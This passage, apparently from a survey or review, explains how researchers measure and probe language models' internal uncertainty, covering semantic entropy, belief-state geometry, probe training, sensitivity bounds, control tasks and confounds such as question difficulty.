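Like output probability, next-token entropy depends on wording. If a model is sure that the capital of France is Paris but is equally likely to begin its answer with "Paris" or "It's", its first token has an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy can also be misleadingly low when a model declines to answer. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), first-token entropy separated uncertain errors from confident ones with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 in three models. When the comparisons included questions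 the model had declined, the AUROC fell to around chance or below in two of the three. This is probably because refusals tend to begin with the same few words, so a model that declines because it doesn't know the answer can be sure of its first token.

The same study illustrates the difference between correctness and uncertainty. Its probe learned to predict whether any of six answers to a question was correct. The probe separated uncertain errors from confident ones less well than entropy did, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.71.

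### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures the spread of a model's answers over meanings instead of wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers to a question and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which they check with a second language model. In the simplest version, $p_k$ is the share of the samples in group $k$, and the semantic entropy is

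$$H_{\text{SE}} = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Suppose a model answers the Yokozuna question with 1972 six times, 1966 three times and 1970 once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits (summed before rounding). The entropy would be the same whichever year was right. If the model gives the same wrong answer to another question ten times, there is one group with a share of 1 and the entropy is 0 bits, even though the correctness label is "incorrect" for both questions.

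| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the model knows | The right answer ten times | 0 bits | Correct |
| A fact the model guesses at | Groups of 6, 3 and 1, the largest wrong | 1.30 bits | Incorrect |
| A misconception the model has absorbed | The same wrong answer ten times | 0 bits | Incorrect |
| "Name a prime number below 10" | Groups of 3, 3, 2 and 2, all right | 1.97 bits | Correct |

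For the known fact and the guess, a single signal could match both the correctness and uncertainty labels. For the misconception, a correctness probe and an uncertainty probe must give different results if both work, because the first should flag the answer as wrong and the second should not flag it as uncertain. Their results must also differ for the prime numbers. Researchers who want to know what a probe has learned should therefore test it on these two types of question.

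Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, may name the right protein variant on one attempt and the wrong one on another. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning. In an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

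*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's default answer and fifteen further samples all have the same wrong meaning. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an AUROC of 0.46 for detecting these errors with semantic entropy, compared with 0.88 for other errors. A value below 0.5 makes sense because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers have a little. Self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models, and the 2026 paper finds that reasoning before answering makes errors more consistent.

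Researchers disagree about whether to train probes on correctness or semantic entropy. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained on correctness separated right answers from wrong ones, while probes trained on semantic entropy did not. It attributes the failure to confident errors, which are especially common on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, prefer semantic entropy, arguing that it is a property of the model itself and so should be easier to find in hidden states than truth, which depends on outside information. A probe meant to catch errors needs a label that includes confident ones, but semantic entropy is the closer label for testing whether a model represents its own uncertainty, because a model that confidently repeats a misconception is not uncertain.

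Semantic entropy is still only an estimate from behaviour, and a small sample can miss uncertainty. If a model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, ten samples will all agree about 60% of the time, and the estimate will then be 0 bits when the true value is 0.29. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) suggests drawing more samples until the estimate is good enough. The estimate can also be wrong when the method groups answers incorrectly. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues about a British broadcaster's digital service, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and so treated a consistent answer as uncertain.

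Kossen and colleagues label each entropy "high" or "low" before training. They choose the threshold that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. For example, entropies of 0, 0.2, 1.3 and 1.5 bits would be split between 0.2 and 1.3. Since the threshold depends on the set of questions, an entropy of 1.3 bits could count as high in one study and low in another.

### Unanswerable questions and stated confidence

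Some researchers label questions by whether they have an answer. A question about the birth year of an invented wrestler is labeled unanswerable, because even a well-informed observer could not answer it. This label estimates uncertainty from the input, so it describes the question rather than the model. The question gets the same label whether a model confidently invents a year or gives widely varying answers. A model can also be highly uncertain about a question that has an answer.

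Stated confidence, by contrast, is a behavioural measure, like the ratings that Geurts and colleagues collected. It is easy to collect and applies to any question, but it reflects other influences as well as uncertainty, such as a habit of saying "90%". A probe that predicts stated confidence may have found the source of the report, or only an early trace of the number the model is about to write. No choice of label can show whether that number depends on an internal signal of uncertainty, because that is a causal question.

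### Missing knowledge and ambiguity

The prime-number question has a high semantic entropy even though the model isn't missing any knowledge. Researchers commonly distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain however much data the model had. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes this distinction in a survey of the field. Uncertainty about Yokozuna's birth year is epistemic, while uncertainty about the next toss of a fair coin is aleatoric.

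Ambiguous questions fall somewhat outside this division. Asked when President George Bush was born, a model might answer 1924 half the time and 1946 the other half, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Both answers are right, one for the father and one for the son. Training on more biographies would not settle which man is meant, but a middle initial in the question would. Walker and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in vision, where a flat drawing of a cube fits two solid shapes equally well.

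A researcher can often tell these cases apart by changing the prompt. If specifying the president brings the entropy down to zero, the model could already supply both dates and the question was unclear. If the entropy falls to zero only when the prompt includes a biography, the model was missing the fact. Neither change would lower the entropy for the coin toss. A single entropy value doesn't distinguish the three cases, so a probe trained on a mixture of them could learn something they share or learn to detect whichever is most common.

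### An ideal observer of two coins

For a few artificial problems, researchers can calculate exactly how uncertain an observer should be. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random and keeps it hidden. The first shows A with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. After one toss shows A, the ideal observer's probability for the first coin is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

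If the next toss shows B, the two results are equally likely under either coin, and the probability returns to 0.5.

| Tosses seen | Probability of the first coin | Entropy about the coin | Probability that the next toss is A | Entropy about the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
| A | 0.80 | 0.72 bits | 0.68 | 0.90 bits |
| A, B | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 0.50 | 1.00 bits |
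| A, A | 0.94 | 0.32 bits | 0.76 | 0.79 bits |
| A, A, A, A, A | 0.999 | 0.01 bits | 0.80 | 0.72 bits |

After five A's, the observer is almost certain which coin is being tossed but still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the next toss. The uncertainty about the coin is epistemic, and the remaining uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric. A language model trained to continue such sequences only has to predict the next toss, so the question is whether its hidden states also track the probability of each coin.

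For this source, a linear probe cannot show whether a model tracks the source separately from its next prediction. The probability of A on the next toss is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of the first coin, so if a linear probe can recover one from a hidden state, it can also recover the other. Testing for separate tracking requires a source for which the two probabilities can vary independently.

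### Belief states in transformers

A hidden Markov model is a more general version of the coin game, in which the source can change state between symbols. (Its concealed states, called source states below, have nothing to do with a language model's hidden states.) If someone swaps the coins with probability 0.1 after each toss, then after one A the probability of the first coin is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. In general, if the row vector $\eta$ holds the observer's probability for each source state, the updated belief after symbol $x$ is

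$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of producing $x$ while moving from one state to another. Multiplying by the column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, adds up the results to give the total needed to make the new probabilities sum to 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on sequences from such sources. For a source with three states, every belief is a point in a triangle, and the ideal observer's possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to these beliefs and recovered the fractal. It emerged gradually during training and also appeared in data they had not used for the fit. When they fitted the map to beliefs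 shuffled among the inputs, it sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting method alone did not produce the fractal.

To separate beliefs from next-token predictions, the researchers used a source that produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. After seeing the first bit, an observer expects the second to be 0 or 1 with equal probability, but must remember the first to predict the third. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between ideal beliefs with an R-squared of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. No single layer held all the beliefs in this case, so the researchers had to combine the activations from every layer. A probe on one layer would have missed much of the representation.

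These networks were trained only on their artificial sources, which had just three to five states. In the later *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a transformer trained on two interacting sources represented beliefs about each one, with R-squared values of at least 0.992. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used something closer to language. Jerpelea steered a model in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring, as it wrote ordinary text, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction, and then trained a small transformer on the text. A probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs about the current direction with an R-squared of 0.49. A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognising the direction in the recent words, and only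 the difference between the two scores suggests that the first transformer had learned how the directions follow one another.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models that had not been trained on the sources. They gave each model 20,000 symbols from one of 40 sources and trained probes on its hidden states late in the sequence, once its predictions had settled. The best layer's R-squared ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. In two of the four families of sources, hidden states predicted the ideal beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities did, so the probes were recovering more than those probabilities. A third family gave mixed results. In the fourth, as with the two coins, beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could separate them.

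They also changed the hidden states to match the belief that a different sequence would have produced. The models' predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. This is evidence of functionality as well as sensitivity. However, changing a belief usually changes the next-token probabilities it implies, and the effect might depend only on those probabilities. Changes that left these probabilities intact still altered later layers, but it is not known whether they affected predictions further ahead. The researchers had also selected sources that the models could predict well and whose beliefs form distinctive patterns.

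These studies come closer to the code-driven approach than most probing does, because the probe recovers a distribution over source states, whose spread gives the uncertainty. However, researchers still compute the target from the input, assuming that the model reasons about the source as the ideal observer does. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a case where this assumption fails. Llama 3.2 read a series of random numbers whose average suddenly changed, and its predictions moved to the new average much faster than those of an ideal observer who assumed a constant source. The model behaved as if sources can change, which is reasonable for a system trained on human text. A label computed from that observer would have been a wrong measure of the model's uncertainty just after the change.

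### Next-token uncertainty and uncertainty about facts

A language model's output layer represents uncertainty about the next token by construction. The training loss for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a passage continues with one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, the average loss is lowest, at 0.88 bits, when the model gives them those probabilities. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would raise the average loss to 1.10 bits.

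Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel make the same point in *Representations of uncertainty* (2021) about networks trained in this way to classify images. The last layer before the output comes to encode the posterior over the classes, though often with poor calibration. In a language model, the output probabilities are a fixed function of the final hidden state, so a sufficiently flexible probe will be able to decode next-token entropy from that state. That result does not show whether the model represents uncertainty in any other form.

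A model's uncertainty about the next token can be lower or higher than its uncertainty about a fact. When it is about to write Yokozuna's birth year, it may be nearly certain that the next token is "19" but very uncertain about the year. It may also be certain of an answer but uncertain how to phrase it. Models are also trained to predict the text people write, so if 70% of the relevant texts repeat a misconception, a perfectly trained model will give the misconception a probability of 0.7, even if other passages in its training data establish the truth.

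Koblinger and colleagues distinguish systems that represent uncertainty only about the variable needed for the current decision from those that represent it about many variables at once. Someone looking for their bicycle in a crowded rack at dusk might represent only uncertainty about where it is, or also uncertainty about each bicycle's colour and shape. A language model's output layer guarantees that it represents uncertainty about the next token. The belief-state experiments show that hidden states can also carry uncertainty about the state of the source generating the text, at least when the source is simple enough for researchers to calculate the correct posterior. Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for Yokozuna's birth year, so probes for uncertainty about facts have to rely on correctness, semantic entropy or another imperfect label.

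## Testing sensitivity by training a probe

Once researchers have chosen a label, they can measure how sensitive the hidden states are to it by training a probe to predict the label from them. They choose a token position and a layer, split the data by question, fit a regularised linear probe and compute its loss on new questions. Then they repeat the procedure with shuffled labels and with an untrained network to see what loss to expect without an uncertainty signal.

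### Choosing a position and a layer

The token position at which a probe reads the hidden state should match the claim being tested. At the last token of the question, the probe must predict whether the model will succeed. After the answer, the hidden state also reflects what the model wrote, so a probe can assess the answer itself. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) treats these as two separate tasks, reading the hidden state either just before the answer or at the answer's second-last token.

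The probe's position can make a large difference. *HARISSA* (2026), a system for running language models on local devices, used probes before and after the answer. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the AUROC was 0.63 before and 0.83 after. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it was 0.81 before and 0.92 after.

Orgad and colleagues got their best results by probing the tokens that carry the answer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that finding these tokens requires the correct answer and often a second language model. It instead uses the last token of the first sentence, since models tend to answer early.

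When a model reasons before answering, the point at which it answers can be hard to identify. Kirin originally read the hidden states up to the line on which the model gives its final answer, and described the result as "strictly pre-answer". A later audit of one set of logic questions found that 56% of the responses had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been detecting whether a stated conclusion was correct instead of predicting success. In a new test, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of responses that had not yet stated any answer. The probe still predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758.

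Labels need a similar check. With a limit of 224 tokens per response, Kirin's model appeared to solve 60.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that could be scored were correct. Many of the original responses had been labelled "incorrect" only because the model ran out of tokens.

For the layer, researchers usually keep the one that does best on a separate development set.

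### Fitting the probe

A linear probe with 4,096 weights and only 1,000 training questions can generally fit any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. Regularisation discourages this by adding a penalty for large weights. The probe minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[y_i\log_2 \hat{y}_i + (1-y_i)\log_2(1-\hat{y}_i)\bigr] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\hat{y}_i$ is the probe's predicted probability of a correct answer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers first rescale each activation to have the same variance, so that the penalty treats them alike. They must choose $\lambda$ without looking at the test questions, and all the answers to one question must stay on the same side of every split.

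The test set also has to be large enough, which often means having enough wrong answers. Kirin measured how much hidden states add to simple features such as response length. In the first 170 logic questions, the test set had only about 19 wrong answers, and the hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.141, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.290. On 510 further questions, the increase was 0.095, with a narrower interval from 0.038 to 0.157. Kirin computed these intervals by resampling whole questions, because answers to the same question are not independent.

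*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) recommends a small pilot study to estimate how much data is needed to compare two probes or two layers. The target is a power of at least 0.8, or at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

### From held-out loss to a bound on sensitivity

The log loss on a question is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gave to the actual outcome. If the probe gives a 90% chance of a correct answer, its loss is 0.15 bits when the answer is correct and 3.32 bits when it is wrong. Let $L$ be the average loss over new questions. Pohl and colleagues use it to estimate sensitivity:

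$$\frac{I(s;r)}{H(s)} \;\geq\; \frac{H(s) - L}{H(s)}$$

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. The entropy of correctness, $H(s)$, is 0.971 bits, which is also the loss of a probe that ignores the hidden states and always predicts 60%. If a trained probe has a loss of 0.80 bits, the sensitivity is at least (0.971 − 0.80) / 0.971, or 0.18.

This is a lower bound because a probe's expected loss has two parts, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) show in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*:

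$$L = H(s \mid r) + D$$

The first part, $H(s \mid r)$, is the uncertainty that would remain even if someone made perfect use of the hidden state. The second, $D$, is the cost of the probe's own errors in turning the hidden state into a probability. It can't be negative, so the loss can overstate the remaining uncertainty but never understate it. (A loss measured on a finite test set can be too low by chance, so the bound needs an interval too.)

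Poor calibration can make the bound on sensitivity much lower. For example, a model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. A probe gives a high score to 60 of the questions, 51 of which the model answered correctly, and a low score to the other 40, 9 of which it answered correctly. The probe's AUROC is 0.81. If the two scores are probabilities of 0.85 and 0.225, which match the real frequencies, the loss is 0.67 bits and the sensitivity is at least 0.31. If the scores are 0.99 and 0.01, the AUROC is the same, but the loss rises to 1.21 bits and the bound falls to −0.24. A negative bound is uninformative, since sensitivity is never below zero. Researchers who want to report sensitivity should therefore calibrate the probe on separate data first. For the same reason, a published AUROC cannot be converted into a sensitivity.

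### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

If a probe trained on shuffled labels scores above chance on new questions, something is wrong with the procedure. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran this check on small networks trained on artificial tasks, with ten shuffles per probe. On a task with a baseline accuracy of 50%, the average accuracy with shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while probes trained on the real labels reached almost 100%. Related items that share a label in the real data, such as ten answers to one question, should still share one after shuffling. Otherwise the check can miss a leak between the training and test sets.

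Shuffling also shows how much a search over layers inflates the score. Researchers can repeat the entire search with shuffled labels and record the best layer's score each time.

An untrained network has the same architecture as the model but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because a standard analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number, it found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The 2025 paper ran a similar test on BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomized. Using the network's hidden states for 300 film reviews, a probe predicted whether a review was positive better than chance.

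Even after correcting for the number of tests, a probe can succeed on an untrained network, because random layers pass on real information about the words in the input. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the activations of three language models for readable features and got average scores of 0.76 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. The same search on untrained versions gave 0.60 to 0.68. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), training made almost no difference to the probe scores. Probes on a network that designs molecules predicted how drug-like a molecule was with a score of 0.586, compared with 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so it had clearly learned something that the probes did not measure.

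An untrained language model produces gibberish, so its answers cannot be used to make the labels. A useful comparison uses labels from the trained model's answers for both probes, with hidden states from the trained model for one probe and from the untrained model for the other. If the two probes score about the same, the wording of the questions is enough to explain the result.

### When a probe fails

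A low score doesn't show that the information is absent, because the hidden state may hold it in a form that the probe can't use. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the model is uncertain exactly when they differ. The two numbers together determine whether the model is uncertain, but the best a linear probe can do is predict 50% every time, with a loss of 1 bit. A probe that could multiply the two numbers would make no errors.

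The information may also be spread over several layers, as in one of the belief-state experiments by Shai and colleagues.

A probe may also fail because its training went badly. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, trained the same classifier repeatedly on one language task and found that its accuracy varied by as much as 8% from run to run. In a subtler case, Kirin studied a "looped" model, which applies the same 48 layers four times to each token. Probes trained on the first pass did much worse on the fourth, as if the early hidden states encoded the signal differently. But probes trained on the fourth pass worked almost as well on the first pass as probes trained on that pass. Kirin argues that the first pass holds the same signal more faintly, so a probe trained on it estimates the signal's direction poorly.

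### Why success shows less than it seems

By the data processing inequality, a layer of a model with fixed weights cannot hold information about the label that the input text lacks, so a successful probe does not by itself show that the model has worked something out about its own chances. The layers also seem to lose no information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that if a standard transformer language model's starting weights are chosen at random, the probability that two different prompts lead to exactly the same hidden state at the last token is zero. They also looked for such collisions in six language models, in billions of comparisons, and found none. Rounding numbers to low precision can break the guarantee.

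They also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the hidden states at every position in one layer. Starting from the first position, it tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the hidden state there, then moves to the next position. The last hidden state alone also identifies the prompt in principle, but they leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work.

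Suppose a model always picks its most probable token and every question has one correct answer. Someone with unlimited computing power could recover the question from the last hidden state, run the model on it, look up the correct answer and determine without error whether the model will be right. The hidden state's true sensitivity to correctness is therefore 1. Since the proof also covers networks before training, an untrained network's hidden states have a true sensitivity of 1 as well. The bound of 0.18 in the earlier example was correct, but true sensitivity doesn't distinguish a model that represents its uncertainty from one that only preserves the question.

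What a probe finds is information in usable form. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They restrict the observer to a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes, and define

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to s) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(s) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(s \mid h)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(s)$ is the lowest loss any predictor in the family can achieve without seeing the hidden state $h$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(s \mid h)$ is the lowest it can achieve with it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates the definition with a model that translates English into French. Encrypting the English text destroys no information in Shannon's sense, but the model can no longer use it.

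Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. In the example of the two numbers, a linear probe can extract nothing at first, but it can extract the full bit if the next layer multiplies the numbers and stores the product. Kirin's looped model shows such an increase. On a task of picking the best of several finished answers, a probe at layer 8 was right 40% of the time after the first pass, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% by chance. The text was the same on every pass, so the model must have been putting the information into a more readable form.

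If a linear probe has a loss of 0.80 bits, the natural interpretation is that a linear readout can extract at least 0.17 bits of information about correctness. This describes how the model has arranged its information, which is closer to what people mean by a representation.

### Simple or flexible probes

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, partly because they use probes for different purposes. Pohl and colleagues distinguish between using a decoder to estimate how much information neural activity contains, which favours flexible models, and using it to model how the rest of the brain reads that activity. Neuroscientists with the second aim often use linear decoders, assuming that a single downstream neuron could read what a linear decoder finds. This assumption suits language models well, because attention and feed-forward steps both begin by rescaling the numbers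 in the residual stream and taking weighted sums of them.

Pimentel and colleagues argue for flexible probes. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, so there is no reason to restrict the probe. In terms of mutual information, there is no difference between finding the answer in the representation and "learning the task", which critics worry a powerful probe does instead.

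Their own theorem makes this goal less attractive. They prove that BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, as long as different sentences get different representations. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of language and nothing about BERT. They accept this and call for research on how easily a probe can extract the information.

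Their experiments also show how far real probes are from perfect. They trained multi-layer networks to identify parts of speech from the vectors of BERT and of fastText, a simpler system that gives each word the same vector in every context. The estimated information about parts of speech was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Basque it was 0.06 bits lower, although in theory BERT's vectors can't contain less information than a vector that depends only on the word.

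*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers a compromise by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A more complicated probe therefore scores better only if its predictions save more bits than its longer description adds.

The choice between a linear probe and a small neural network seems to matter little to the score when the probe is trained to tell truth from error. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trained both kinds at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on four datasets, and their curves were nearly identical. A linear probe is still the better test of whether a model represents its uncertainty, because a hidden state is all but guaranteed to contain the information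 in some form. A linear probe's success shows that later layers could easily read the signal, though not that they do.

### Control tasks

Even a linear probe may succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that identify parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always be an adverb and "ran" always an adjective. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

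| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural network predicts meaningless tags almost as accurately as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the network to ten units barely reduces its accuracy on the real task and makes memorising much harder. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

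Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from making individual words easier to recognise.

Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks penalise memorisation, which is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags can only come from the probe. Its prompt-based method reached 74.5% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Still, Belinkov reports that selectivity is almost equivalent to the alternative that Pimentel and colleagues proposed.

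Belinkov also notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, and uncertainty about a question is such a property. Shuffling the labels would not work, because if every test question is new, even a probe that memorised every training example would score at chance. A control task needs something that appears in both the training and test questions. With questions about people, researchers could give each person a random label and test the probe on new questions about the same people. A high score would show that the probe can identify a person and memorise their label, which it could also have done with the real labels.

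### How well uncertainty probes perform

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained language models to predict whether they know the answer to a question. They also introduced P(True), which prompts a model to judge whether its own answer is correct. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) uses this method, called SAPLMA, as a baseline and describes it as reading the last layer at the last token. Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness.

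More recent studies often combine several layers or tokens. Van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how unevenly each attention component spreads its attention and trained a linear classifier on these measurements. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and at names and numbers. The best layer may depend on the label, since probes for semantic entropy improved with depth in the small Qwen model that Shi and colleagues studied.

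Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, use the hidden states from every layer at every token of the response. For each token, their method (SIVR) measures the spread of these states across layers, in both size and direction, and includes the entropy of the model's prediction as another feature. A small transformer then processes the whole sequence of features. In a response that called Praia a city in Portugal, the spread jumped at the word "Portugal". Their AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

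| Dataset | P(True) | SAPLMA | SIVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| MGSM (multilingual school mathematics) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

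The scores depend more on the dataset than on the method. SIVR ranges from 0.64 to 0.89 across datasets, but it never beats SAPLMA by more than about 0.12. On MMLU with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, both methods were at chance, with 0.51 and 0.50. The trivia results alone would give a very different impression of these models than the MMLU results alone.

SIVR's higher scores are also harder to interpret as evidence of a representation. Its classifier is flexible, and one of its inputs is the entropy of the model's output. No part of the language model receives the separate hidden states from all its layers, because each layer receives only the running sum. The spread across layers may be an excellent warning sign for users, but a later layer could not read it as it could read a direction in a single hidden state.

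A probe can also score highly because the model was trained to produce the signal. *HARISSA* fine-tunes its language model to predict correctness at the end of the answer, which improves the probe's performance at that point and barely changes the answers. A probe's success on a model trained this way is not evidence that ordinary language models represent their uncertainty.

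## Testing specificity against difficulty, topic and output probability

A probe can score well on new questions, and at chance with shuffled labels, and still track something other than uncertainty. To pass the specificity test, the probe must keep tracking the model's uncertainty while a rival feature stays the same. Walker and colleagues list reaction time, attention, exploration and task difficulty among the rivals that brain studies have tested. For a language model, the main rivals are difficulty, topic and output probability.

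| Rival feature | What would give it away | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for any model | The probe predicts other models' errors just as well | Compare right and wrong answers to one question |
| Topic | The probe separates topics but is near chance within each | Score each topic separately |
| Rarity of the entity | Scores follow a name's frequency even when the model's uncertainty doesn't differ | Match names by frequency |
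| Answer length | The score drops when all answers have the same length | Read at a fixed token |
| Hedging words | The score changes when someone deletes "I think" | Compare answers with the same wording |
| Output probability | The probe adds nothing to the model's own token probabilities | Put those probabilities in the baseline |

Difficulty, topic and rarity can cause uncertainty, as low contrast does in vision. Answer length and hedging are partly effects of uncertainty. Researchers can safely hold a cause fixed as long as uncertainty still varies for other reasons, but holding an effect fixed is riskier because it can remove part of the signal they want to find.

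Of the three confounds, difficulty is the most suspect because hidden states carry so much information about it. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports correlations of up to 0.88 between a linear probe's predictions and how hard human students find competition mathematics problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes on hidden states from before the answer to predict both human difficulty and the model's own success rate on the same problems. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. A baseline that used only the words of the problem reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for success rate.

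A probe trained on correctness can therefore easily use a strong signal of general difficulty. In one model, gpt-oss-20b, the probe still predicted failures better than human difficulty ratings did, so it was not merely recovering those ratings. It could still have been tracking difficulty for language models in general.

### Matched sets and pairs of answers

The simplest control is to build a set of questions in which a rival variable, such as topic, cannot predict whether the model answers correctly. The researcher pairs each question the model gets wrong with one it gets right, matched on topic, length and how famous the person in the question is. A probe that still separates the two groups must be using something other than these three properties.

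Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 geography questions correctly but only 30 of 100 chess questions. A readout that gives every geography question one score and every chess question a lower one has an AUROC of 0.81 across all 200 questions, but only 0.5, chance level, within each topic. Scoring the topics separately reveals that the readout distinguishes only topics, and it doesn't require discarding any questions.

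A question set can also accidentally create a rival explanation for a probe's success. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes sets that combine easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. In such a set, "correct" and "before the cutoff" are almost the same label, so a probe could succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The study added questions about obscure older facts, which the model often got wrong, and then tested the probe only on questions about facts from before the cutoff.

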